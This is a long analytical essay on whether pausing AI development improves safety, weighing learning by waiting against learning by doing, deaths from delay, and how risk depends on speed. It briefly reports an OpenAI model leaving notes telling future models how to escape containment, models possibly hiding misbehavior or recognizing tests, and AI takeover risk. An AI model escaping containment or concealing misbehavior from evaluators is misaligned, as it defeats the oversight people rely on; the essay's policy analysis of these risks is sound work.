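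An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the coast of California, but a biologist can study whether a forest plant has medicinal uses without cutting down the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental decisions resemble the biologist's, because the main uncertainty is about harm, which scientists can usually study separately from the project. They also thought that somebody has to plan and pay for this research. The name "learning by waiting" is therefore slightly misleading, since a delay without research may teach people nothing.

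If people have to build something to learn, the next question is how much. Suppose the builders in the worked example can first make a version one-tenth the size. It is worth +10 in the good case and −40 in the bad one, and it reveals which case is true. If the good case is true, they build the rest in the next period, which adds 81. This plan is worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 40 = 64.8, which is a little worse than waiting if waiting is sure to reveal the truth (72), but far better than waiting if waiting reveals nothing (0).

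But if even the small version could do the full damage, the plan is worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 400 = −7.2, and it would be better not to build at all. So learning by doing is a reason to go ahead only if people can do it in steps whose failures they would survive.

People disagree about how much today's AI models can teach developers about making later ones safe. Developers learn a lot from current models' failures, most of which do limited damage. But Soares has compared building a superintelligence to launching a space probe, because engineers may have no chance to repair either one afterward. If the most important failures appear only in systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, weaker models are poor substitutes for those systems, and neither waiting nor cautious building will teach people what they need to know. Soares's argument is usually cited as a reason to fear going ahead, but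 it also makes it harder to defend the premise that people will be better able to build the technology safely later, because it leaves researchers with less to learn from during a pause.

The theory is less clear-cut for slowing a project than for stopping it completely. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices, or for benefits that rise linearly with the project's size. For choices of degree, the economist Larry Epstein argued in 1980 that the prospect of learning more can sometimes justify committing more now. A firm might buy extra machines this year so that it can expand quickly if next year's price is high. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the usual result holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. AI could be an exception, though, if investing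 in stronger models today gives safety researchers the tools to act on what they learn later.

### How climate economists argued about timing

In the 1990s, climate economists arguing about when to cut carbon dioxide emissions also disagreed about whether useful knowledge would arrive by itself. In their case, however, cutting emissions was the expensive project, and waiting meant continuing the dangerous activity.

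Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued in *Nature* in 1996 that the world could reach the same eventual concentration of carbon dioxide more cheaply by making most of its emissions cuts later. Power stations last for decades, and replacing them when they wear out costs less than scrapping them early. Cleaner technology would also get cheaper with time. They still saw a need for early research, because the later cuts would depend on it.

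Michael Grubb replied in 1997 that time alone doesn't make technology cheaper. Companies improve clean technology largely by building and selling it, and they have little reason to do that until somebody requires or rewards lower emissions. If governments delay emissions cuts, they may also delay the improvements that were supposed to make later cuts cheap, while companies build more coal-fired power stations.

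In 2000 Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai built a model in which emissions cuts can become cheaper through research and development or through practice. If progress comes from research and development, the prospect of cheaper cuts is a reason to do less now and more later. If it comes from practice, that prospect is still a reason to wait, but there is also a reason to start, because each early cut teaches people how to make the next one. Theory alone can't determine which of these reasons is stronger.

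AI safety researchers might likewise learn mainly from separate research, as Wigley and his colleagues supposed of clean technology, or mainly from building and using new models, as Grubb would have expected. The climate case also shows that waiting can be irreversible. The OECD notes that it may be impossible to recover either the money spent on cutting emissions or the climate that existed before the delay. Either course may therefore close off some choices, so it isn't always simple to pick the one that "keeps our choices open".

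### The argument that a pause starves safety research

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the nonprofit EleutherAI, applied the idea of learning by doing to AI in September 2023, six months after the open letter that asked for a pause. Belrose argued that engineers almost never get a complex system right on the first try, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and watch again. A pause would interrupt this process by limiting safety researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well.

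Belrose also argued that safety research and capabilities research are almost inseparable. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers is one of the main methods for making them safer, and it also makes them much more useful. If the same work produces both safety and capability, stopping capabilities research may also stop safety research.

Belrose argued from history, calling the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 the last "pause." Safety researchers then had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on, so they worked on theory and toy problems. Belrose considered most of their work useless or misleading for the systems that came later, and expected a new pause to bring another "winter," in which plausible mistakes would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

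This comparison is limited because the relevant systems didn't exist before 2020, so researchers had to guess what they would be like. During a real pause, researchers could keep testing and taking apart the best models already built. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, while a pause now would leave them with models that can carry out much of AI research themselves. Belrose's objection therefore becomes weaker as models improve, unless the important problems always appear first in the next model.

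Some problems do seem to appear only in stronger models. Fist and colleagues describe a report that an OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking ability, left notes telling future models how to escape the company's containment measures. It is still unclear what the notes contained. It is hard to see how anyone could have studied behavior like this in GPT-4, so Belrose was right that researchers would learn things from stronger models that they couldn't have learned from weaker ones.

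But Belrose's argument also assumes that safety knowledge will keep up with the danger. There was no pause after 2023, and safety researchers got the stronger models Belrose wanted them to have. According to Fist and colleagues, recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, show that companies are already having trouble monitoring and controlling what they build. Researchers can learn from each new model, but each also adds to the danger, and the record so far doesn't establish whether the knowledge or the danger is growing faster.

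### Barnett and Greenblatt on a two-year pause

In 2025 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, discussed how much a pause would improve safety. Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within thirty years at about 4 percent, and was "very skeptical" that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. Like Belrose, Barnett thought that good safety research depends on constant feedback, though Barnett meant feedback from developing AI and using it in the real world. Barnett added that theoretical safety research had contributed almost nothing to the safety of existing systems.

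Greenblatt defended a narrower proposal, a pause of about two years that would start around the time when AI systems can do all the work relevant to safety. It would stop increases in general capability, but businesses could keep finding uses for existing models. Nobody would need to slow down if at least two and a half years would pass anyway between AI that can match human AI researchers and AI that is far beyond human ability. Greenblatt guessed that a pause like this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a half, or maybe a third.

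Greenblatt and Barnett give similar probabilities of extinction. Greenblatt gave an 85 percent chance that transformative AI arrives within the thirty years, a 30 percent chance of takeover if it does, and a 25 percent chance that a takeover kills everyone. Together, these imply about a 6 percent chance of extinction, compared with Barnett's 4 percent. They disagree about how bad a takeover would be if people survived it. But their disagreement about what a pause would achieve is mostly about future capability, so arguing that the danger is greater than Barnett thinks would do little to resolve it.

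Greenblatt's main reason was that a pause would allow more safety work. Without one, researchers might have only a few months between when AI automates AI research and when they have to hand safety work over to AI systems, and perhaps 7 percent of the effort in those months would go to alignment. With a pause, they would have two years, ten times as long, and perhaps 70 percent of the effort would go to alignment.

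This estimate implies a level of safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk. Ten times ten is a hundredfold increase in work, or between six and seven doublings. If each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, that fraction has to be about 10 percent to halve the risk, or about 6 percent to cut it by a third. Neither figure seems unreasonably high.

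However, this calculation gives no credit to safety work done before the critical months. Greenblatt acknowledged that there would be plenty of it, but said that it might not carry over to the new systems. If it does carry over and is worth a tenth as much as all the work done during the pause, the pause multiplies the total by only ten. Each doubling then has to remove about 19 percent of the remaining risk for the pause to halve the risk. Doubling the total takes more extra time if today's safety research is better.

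Greenblatt similarly used Barnett's low opinion of theoretical work to argue for the pause. If research done years in advance is nearly worthless, then most of the useful research has to happen once powerful systems exist, which is when this pause would take place. Greenblatt also thought the complaint about theory was out of date. Among 32 top-ranked posts about AI from 2024 on a forum where many safety researchers write, Greenblatt counted about seven posts of empirical research and none of theoretical research.

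Greenblatt's best point in reply is that people need time to see how a system behaves, understand what went wrong and try a correction. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less than a year, going ahead at full speed breaks that feedback loop too. Belrose had similarly argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in capability are dangerous because they leave no time to correct mistakes. Belrose opposed a pause partly because gradual progress seemed to be the default, while Greenblatt wants one only if progress turns out not to be gradual. They agree more than their conclusions suggest, and evidence about how fast automated research will go could bring them closer together.

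A longer delay might be necessary if the missing knowledge isn't experimental. In another discussion in 2025, Greenblatt debated someone who thought that aligning a very capable AI may require extraordinary skill in philosophy, since people will have to judge whether it is behaving well on questions they can't check. On that view, a pause might need to last ten to thirty years, or perhaps three to ten with AI's help. Greenblatt put the chance that alignment is that hard at about 5 percent and preferred to aim for a pause of about a year. Greenblatt guessed, with "very low confidence", that a pause of that length would cut the risk from around 40 percent to 20 percent at a reasonably competent company.

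Philosophical work of this kind needs little new computing power, so Belrose's objection barely applies to it. But philosophers don't solve problems on a schedule, so somebody who expects the knowledge to come from them should be least confident about when it will arrive.

### What the evidence from 2026 adds

Fist and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic's models far outperformed two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. This is some of the most direct evidence that safety work can go faster. If the result holds for other safety problems, a pause at today's level of capability could produce far more research than the same pause would have in 2023.

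That condition is very uncertain. The comparison group was only two people, and researchers could score progress on this problem with a number. Much of what worries people about advanced AI has no such score. Fist and colleagues, writing about AI progress in general, caution that gains on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones. An AI system that is very good at raising a safety score might be no better than people at noticing that the score measures the wrong thing.

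The trial also supports both sides of the argument about delay. Safety researchers have these assistants only because companies kept building stronger models, which is learning by doing. But now that the assistants exist, researchers could use them during a pause, and the knowledge they produced would then come from waiting. The same abilities also speed up capabilities research. In another long-running experiment that Fist and colleagues describe, Anthropic's models significantly outperform people at making AI training run faster, given the same amount of time. If automation speeds up both kinds of research equally, safety will not catch up with capability unless somebody deliberately directs more of the work toward safety, for instance through a pause.

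Companies are having trouble monitoring and controlling their own models, which is evidence against the hope that developers will learn to control AI simply by building more of it. It is weaker evidence for delay, because researchers might not find better methods of oversight if companies stopped. Stopping might only keep oversight from falling further behind, which would be worth something, but less than advocates of delay usually promise.

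### What it would take to measure safety productivity

It matters how many percentage points of catastrophic risk a year of safety research removes, but researchers can only estimate this indirectly, because the catastrophe has never happened and might happen only once. Airlines, by contrast, can count accidents per million flights and see whether a new safety rule made a difference.

Researchers could freeze a set of models and ask independent testers to train hidden misbehavior into some of them. A safety team that doesn't know which ones are compromised would try to find and correct the problems. After a year of research, a new team would try again on new examples with the improved methods. The increase in the share of problems found and fixed would roughly measure what the year had produced. Greenblatt proposes something similar for developing safety methods, using models that researchers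 have deliberately made to misbehave.

The same experiment could help separate what researchers learn by waiting from what they learn by working with newer models. One group would work only with the frozen models, and another would also get each newer model as companies finished it. Both would then test their methods on a model that neither had seen. If the groups did about equally well, Belrose's objection to a pause would be much weaker. If the group with the newer models did far better, a pause would greatly hinder safety research.

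A serious difficulty is that a method may seem to remove bad behavior when it has only taught the model to hide it. Greenblatt acknowledges this and says researchers would have to make sure they weren't making detectable misbehavior undetectable. Keeping some tests secret from the people developing the methods would help, though a capable model might still recognize that it was being tested.

Even a perfect experiment would produce only a test score, which someone would still have to translate into risk. Suppose a year's work raised the share of planted problems that researchers find from 60 percent to 80 percent. That might halve the chance of catastrophe if real problems resemble the planted ones, or hardly change it if the dangerous problems are the ones nobody thought to plant. Forecasters could estimate the risk before and after seeing such results, which would at least show how much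 the results should change an informed person's estimate.

Nobody has measured safety productivity in units of risk, so any calculation of how long a delay should last, including Bostrom's, has to assume a value for it. Fist and colleagues say that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast the pace of these changes, and that a proper evaluation will take more than open letters and private studies from AI companies. For now, a government considering a two-year pause would have to rely on personal estimates like Greenblatt's and Barnett's.

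## Counting what the wait costs and who pays

If AI could cure diseases that are incurable today, delaying it by a year to make it safer means another year of deaths from those diseases. An argument for delay assumes that the gain in safety is worth those deaths. Whether that is true depends partly on medicine and economics, but mostly on whose lives count. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore differ by a factor of millions on how much safety a year's delay must add to be justified.

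People who hold the impersonal view count possible future people as well as living ones, including people whose existence depends on our choices. Those who hold the person-affecting view count only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do.

### A delay of ten million years

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took the impersonal view and estimated what humanity loses by staying on Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time, or roughly that many lives per century. Every second of delay in settling it therefore prevents more than ten trillion lives.

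Bostrom concluded that safety should take priority over speed, although his argument may seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. An existential catastrophe, which would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects, would lose nearly the whole future. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of one by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

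A simplified calculation shows where that number comes from. Suppose the good future would last a billion years and each year of it is worth the same. Let p be the chance of reaching it if nobody delays, and D the longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point of extra safety. Then:

(p + 0.01) × (1,000,000,000 − D) = p × 1,000,000,000

D is about 11 million years if p is 90 percent and about 20 million years if p is 50 percent. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by as little as one in a hundred million.

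On this view, someone arguing for delay hardly has to defend the cost premise, but they still have to show that the delay would make the project safer and that it would end.

The calculation also assumes that a good life in a million years matters as much as one today. Most utilitarians accept this, but economists usually discount later benefits. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, starting a year late loses about 1 percent of the future's value, however long the future lasts. If p is 90 percent, one percentage point of safety is then worth a delay of about thirteen months. Anyone who relies on Bostrom's ten million years is therefore also assuming a discount rate close to zero.

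### Counting deaths

In practice, the person-affecting view covers almost nobody except those alive now, though it seems to include many future people. Bostrom explains that any decision with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilizes which egg, and so who is born. If governments delay AI by ten years, most of the people born a century later will be different people from those who would otherwise have lived. The delay can't have made them worse off, because without it they wouldn't have existed.

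On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of living people, by perhaps 40 years on average. Aging and disease also cut lives short. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year.

Matthew Barnett has used a similar number to argue against a pause. Suppose AI carries a 2 percent risk of killing everyone and a ten-year pause would halve it. If about 68 million people die each year of the pause, and AI medicine could have saved them, the pause leads to 680 million deaths. That is 8.3 percent of the world's population, while the risk of extinction falls by one percentage point.

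The claim that AI medicine could have saved them all is the weak step. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people an average of about 1,400 more years. Nobody knows whether that is possible. If AI cured cancer and heart disease but couldn't stop aging, many of the patients it saved would die of something else within a decade or two. A delay would still take years of life from those patients, but far fewer than Barnett's comparison implies.

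Bostrom doubts that AI systems slightly short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But this slow rollout doesn't reduce the number of lives lost to a delay in AI if trials can't begin until AI has found the drug, because delaying AI by a year then moves the whole schedule back by a year. The number of lives lost is the length of the delay in years, times the number of deaths per year, times the share of deaths that the medicine eventually prevents. If it eventually prevents a fifth of all deaths, a two-year delay results in about 25 million additional deaths.

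A slow rollout reduces the loss only if something unrelated to the delay is also holding up the medicine, such as a shortage of clinics, which governments are already building more of. A slow rollout also changes who bears the loss. If the medicine takes thirty years to arrive, many of the patients who miss out have not been born yet, and the person-affecting view mostly excludes them.

This calculation should count only deaths that other medicine wouldn't prevent. Most proposals for delaying AI would let people keep using existing models, so some AI-assisted medical research would continue. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against aging could come from weaker or specialized AI, or without AI, and that it would greatly reduce the harm of waiting. If age-related decline slowed by 90 percent five years from now, a fifty-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now.

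The table shows how much extinction risk one year of delay has to remove to break even. The rows for living people use 62 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. The rows for future people assume a 90 percent chance of a good future without the delay.

| Who counts, and what the technology would do | Percentage points of risk one year of delay has to remove |
|---|---|
| All future people, over a billion years | 0.0000001 |
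| All future people, discounted at 1 percent a year | 0.9 |
| Living people, if the technology would prevent every death | 0.8 |
| Living people, if it would prevent a fifth of deaths | 0.15 |
| Living people, if it would give each person who would have died ten more years | 0.2 |

Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a third to a half. If the initial risk is as high as he thinks, he could defend a pause on any row of the table. Barnett thinks a one-year pause would barely change a risk of about 4 percent, and could reject a pause on every row except the top one.

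### What the delay of Golden Rice cost

Economists have estimated the harm to people from at least one delay outside AI, that of Golden Rice. This genetically modified rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year and makes many more vulnerable to infections. Scientists had a prototype in 1999 and hoped to have commercial varieties by 2002, but a decade later no country had approved one.

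Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what India lost because of this. They started from an earlier study, which found that Indians lost about 2.3 million healthy years of life annually to vitamin A deficiency, counting both early deaths and time spent ill. In that study's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of those years, or 9 percent. Over ten years, this comes to about 2.04 million healthy years. Discounting later years at 3 percent reduces the total to 1,424,680.

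They also asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for waiting to make sense. Their method builds on Arrow and Fisher's work on irreversible decisions, and gives this threshold:

smallest feared cost that justifies waiting = net benefit × (μ + (1 − q)h) ÷ (μ + h)

Here μ is the discount rate, q is the chance that the fears turn out to be unfounded, and h is the chance per year that the government finds out. Wesseler and Zilberman set q at 50 percent and h at 10 percent, so the government could expect to wait ten years for an answer. To justify the delay, the feared cost then has to be at least 61 percent of the net benefit. They valued the benefit at $2.76 billion, counting each healthy year as worth only $500, so the government must have feared a cost of at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year. They took this as a measure of the power of the rice's opponents. But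 the inference holds only if the government was weighing costs and benefits, and it may not have been.

The estimate of lost life depends heavily on the assumption that the rice was ready in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover called that idea "silly," according to Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). As late as 2017, the institute developing the rice said it still had to produce varieties suitable for Asia and show that they improved people's vitamin A levels. Stone had earlier reported, in Washington University in St. Louis' *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*, that the best varieties yielded less than otherwise identical ordinary rice. If the rice had been ready in 2009, the undiscounted loss by 2012 would have been about 610,000 healthy years instead of 2.04 million. If it wasn't ready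 by 2012, India lost no healthy years in that decade from regulators withholding approval.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that breeders had expected to be ready in 2002 and that regulation itself had slowed them down. Regulators approve each genetic modification separately, so breeders had to cross one modified plant into local varieties instead of modifying many varieties at once. This is a fair point, but the estimate should then compare what happened with what breeders would have achieved under looser rules, and nobody knows how many years those rules would have saved.

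It is also unclear who would have eaten the rice. Stone and Glover surveyed and interviewed more than 115 rice farmers in the Philippines and concluded that farmers might have to be paid to plant it. Many families whose children are deficient in vitamin A have no rice land, and those in the mountains won't plant varieties bred for the lowlands. Meanwhile, the Philippines halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with conventional nutrition programs. Wesseler and Zilberman answered that they had chosen India because they expected the problem to last longer there, and added that the alternatives are expensive.

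Vitamin A deficiency kills children, but people dispute when golden rice would have been ready, whether it would have reached those children, and what else could have helped them. Any estimate of deaths from delaying AI has the same weak points, and AI medicine is harder to assess because it has no prototype.

### How much risk the benefits are worth

People also lose economic growth by waiting. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Chad Jones studies how much risk of extinction that growth could justify. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone.

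A year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. That is roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year, the risk costs the equivalent of 6 percent of a year's consumption, so using it is worthwhile. If the chance is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and people should stop at once.

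As people get richer, another car or television matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Eventually they should stop using AI that risks extinction, and how soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit as the one before, people facing a 1 percent annual risk should use AI for forty years. If they survived, they would be 55 times richer by then, but they would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

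Jones also considers a single, all-or-nothing decision to use AI. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that would be worth taking.

| Benefit of each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half of the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

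If extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer, even infinite wealth justifies very little risk. Longer lives justify much more, because their value doesn't fall in the same way. Jones points out that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are in the same units, since a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI. The case for tolerating a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine, and Jones assumes, but does not show, that AI would halve the death rate.

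The table compares using AI now with never using it, so it can't settle whether to delay. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best until the risk can't be lowered any further.

For the same reason, one of Jones's more surprising results has little bearing on a temporary delay. If future generations count for almost as much as the present one and AI halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises above 90 percent, because all those generations would live longer. But a ten-year delay would not deprive later generations of those longer lives, which they would lose only if nobody ever built the AI.

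Societies can also spend money on safety instead of delaying a technology. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, ran ten million simulations with an extinction risk between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range of guesses about how well safety spending works. Counting only people alive today, the best level of spending averaged about 8 percent of a year's economic output, though in a third of the simulations it was zero. Anyone proposing a delay on behalf of living people should therefore explain why more spending on safety wouldn't achieve the same goal with fewer deaths.

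### Whether AI successors count

Advocates of delay often use Bostrom's impersonal argument to dismiss the deaths that a delay would cause. Barnett objects that the argument doesn't fit AI. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life on Earth would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, but AI systems that wiped out humanity might go on to settle them. Utilitarians care about the total amount of well-being or satisfied preferences, whoever has them, so they should count the lives of those AI systems too. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

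Barnett agrees that utilitarians could defend a delay by arguing that AI systems won't be conscious or will have worse goals than people, but says they rarely make that case. In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett considered three moral perspectives and found that only one clearly favored a long delay. Barnett finds that perspective unconvincing.

Some critics accept the charge, saying they value human civilization over an AI civilization that killed everyone and don't mind if that isn't strictly utilitarian. Others reply that people share far more of their values with their grandchildren than they are likely to with AI systems. Barnett answers that developers train those systems on human writing, and that judging them by human values assumes what the critics need to prove. A commenter on the earlier essay argues that most of the value in the distant future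 will depend on what people or AI systems choose to do with their resources after long reflection. The behavior of today's systems may reveal little about those choices.

Barnett is right that the premise needs stating, but even a weak version of it would justify a long delay to a utilitarian. Suppose a future run by AI would be worth 90 percent as much as one run by people, so that a takeover would lose 10 percent of the future's value. In the billion-year example, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about a million years. To avoid this conclusion, Barnett has to say that the AI future is as likely to be better as worse, so that the expected difference in value is roughly zero.

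Barnett says something close to this, and adds that ignorance gives no reason to prefer delay to acceleration. That seems wrong if research could reduce the ignorance. If people stay in control, they can still hand it to AI later, once they know whether AI is conscious and what it wants. AI systems that have taken over are unlikely to hand control back, so waiting has option value. Barnett worries that a delay could entrench bad human values, which is possible, but people have changed their values before.

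### Häggström's objections to counting only the living

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who exist now and leaves the impersonal view for later work. It often favors building superintelligence soon, and on some assumptions even a 95 percent risk of catastrophe wouldn't justify waiting. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this reckless. Bostrom can say that the paper only works out what one moral view implies, but Häggström holds him responsible for publishing that half of the analysis first, when policymakers might act on it.

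Häggström's better objection is that living people care about more than their own well-being. Many of them want humanity to continue after they die, and extinction would frustrate that wish. Bostrom suggests that old people's concern for their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's concern for their grandparents, but this covers only concern for people alive today. The person-affecting view also allows counting living people's hopes for later generations, which would make delay look better. Bostrom mentions such preferences in a footnote but doesn't include them in the calculations.

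Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the public. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life that came with even a 1 percent chance of AI killing them in 2030, and he wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. But patients who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either. Requiring consent for building but not for waiting depends on the further premise that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them. Many people believe this, but Bostrom and Jones give it no weight in their calculations.

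### Who gains and who loses

A delay that is good for living people on average may still be bad for many of them. Age makes the biggest difference. Barnett estimates from actuarial tables that a typical 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3 percent chance of dying before 45, so he could wait twenty years for safer AI at fairly little risk. Someone who is 85 or has a fatal illness probably wouldn't live that long.

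Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, therefore tends to favor an earlier launch. He disagrees with the argument that a person of 70 has already had a full life, so the young have the stronger claim and a longer delay is better. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

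Wealth works in a similar way. Jones notes that extra income matters most to people who have little, so they should be more willing to risk their lives for rapid growth than people who are comfortable. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

All of this assumes the benefits would reach the poor. Golden Rice was free and designed for poor children, but Stone still saw no clear way to get it to them. If AI medicine went first to rich patients in rich countries, the poor would lose less from a delay than Bostrom and Jones suggest, but a catastrophe would still kill them.

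A government that delayed AI could make up some of the loss by spending more on existing treatments. That would save many children who now die of malnutrition and infections. It would do little for an 85-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, who would lose their only chance of a cure so that other people could be safer.

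## Comparing the risk of going ahead with the risk of waiting

Healthy people can also die because of a delay. If a nuclear war or an engineered plague broke out during a ten-year wait for safer AI, and AI could have prevented it, the deaths it caused would count against the wait. Anyone arguing for delay therefore assumes that such dangers are smaller than the danger the delay removes.

Slowing a project down exposes the world to state risks for longer, and these risks build up with time. It lowers the step risk of the advance itself only if going slower makes the advance safer, as many people take for granted that it does.

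### How speed changes the total risk

An economist and an AI investor, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world in which all the risk is state risk. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. In their first model it depends only on how advanced technology is. Progress takes the world through each level of technology once, so:

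total risk = the sum, over all levels, of (hazard rate at that level ÷ speed of progress there)

Doubling the speed of technological progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves the total risk. This holds even if the next few levels are more dangerous than today's, because the world has to pass through them sooner or later. Stopping for good is the worst choice, since any constant hazard rate above zero eventually makes a catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. Each year might be safer than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

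But a limited delay has a small effect. In a simulation that puts today's hazard rate at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent, and leaping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, halting all technology for ten years would lower it by a similar amount. The halt would be worth that risk if it reduced the risk from AI by even one percentage point.

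The model also makes two assumptions that proposals to delay AI don't. First, it speeds up or slows down every technology at once, whereas a delay to AI could leave vaccine research running. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back one dangerous technology while supporting protective ones may well be safer than changing the speed of everything. Second, in the basic model nothing gets safer merely because time passes. They give a counterexample in which safety tools improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances, and speeding up can reduce the chance of survival from above zero to zero. The counterexample is a case of learning by waiting, so their result can't be used to refute someone who has good evidence that people will learn how to make AI safe if they wait.

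Whether slowing down reduces step risk depends on how steeply the hazard rate rises with speed. Suppose one year's progress at full speed carries a step risk of 0.2, and background risk from everything else is 0.01 a year. Let v be the speed, with full speed equal to 1, so the same progress takes 1/v years.

If the hazard rate rises with the square of speed, it is 0.2v² a year, and over 1/v years it adds up to 0.2v. Then:

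total risk = 0.2v + 0.01/v

The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at a speed of about 0.22. The year's progress then takes about 4.5 years, and the total falls from 0.21 to 0.09. (Adding risks like this slightly overstates the probability, because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. A total of 0.21 means a probability of about 19 percent.)

If the hazard rate is only proportional to speed, going at half speed halves the danger per year but doubles the number of years, so the step risk stays at 0.2. The total risk is 0.2 + 0.01/v, so slowing down only adds risk. The table includes a case in between.

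| Speed | Years taken | Total risk if hazard is proportional to speed | If it rises with speed to the power 1.5 | If it rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Even in the case most favorable to slowing down, spending twenty years on the work is as dangerous as rushing through it in one.

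In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. That rate can still be far below the present one, and in the example it is less than a quarter of the present rate. The conclusion therefore doesn't support a general case against slowing down, though the business newsletter 2PM took it as one. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) argues that risk "is not eliminated by waiting" but "is outrun."

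The proportional case doesn't rule out delay either. Slowness has no value in itself in this case, so the argument for delay depends entirely on what people do with the extra time. In the example, taking two years instead of one adds 0.01 of background risk, and safety research offsets this if it cuts the step risk by a twentieth.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models AI development so that the risk of each step depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. One rule Gan considers would reserve most computing power for customers and safety research, stretching an 18-month period of rapid progress to 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. In ten versions of the model where the research does work, rules of this kind lower the chance by 15 to 71 points.

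### What evidence could show how risk depends on speed

A hazard rate proportional to speed would make sense if each new model carried an independent chance of disaster. Chad Jones has modeled risky research this way, as a game of Russian roulette in which it doesn't matter how quickly the player pulls the trigger. A steeper rise would make sense if haste itself caused accidents. Testers might get two weeks with a model instead of two months, and developers might start on the next model before anyone understood the last one.

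Counting serious incidents per year can't show whether speed makes each advance more dangerous unless progress is measured too. Suppose AI companies make twice as much progress this year as last year. If they have twice as many incidents, each advance was as dangerous as before. If they have four times as many, the risk per year may be rising with the square of speed.

Newer models are more capable and may cause more incidents however quickly they are released, and companies may also get better at noticing incidents. It would be fairer to compare developers who made similar advances at about the same time but spent different amounts of time on testing. Researchers could also plant faults in a model and give it to one team for a week and to another for two months. If the second team found hardly any more faults, the extra testing time allowed by slower releases would do little to make each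 advance safer. Researchers would learn little from any of this about a catastrophe that comes without smaller warnings.

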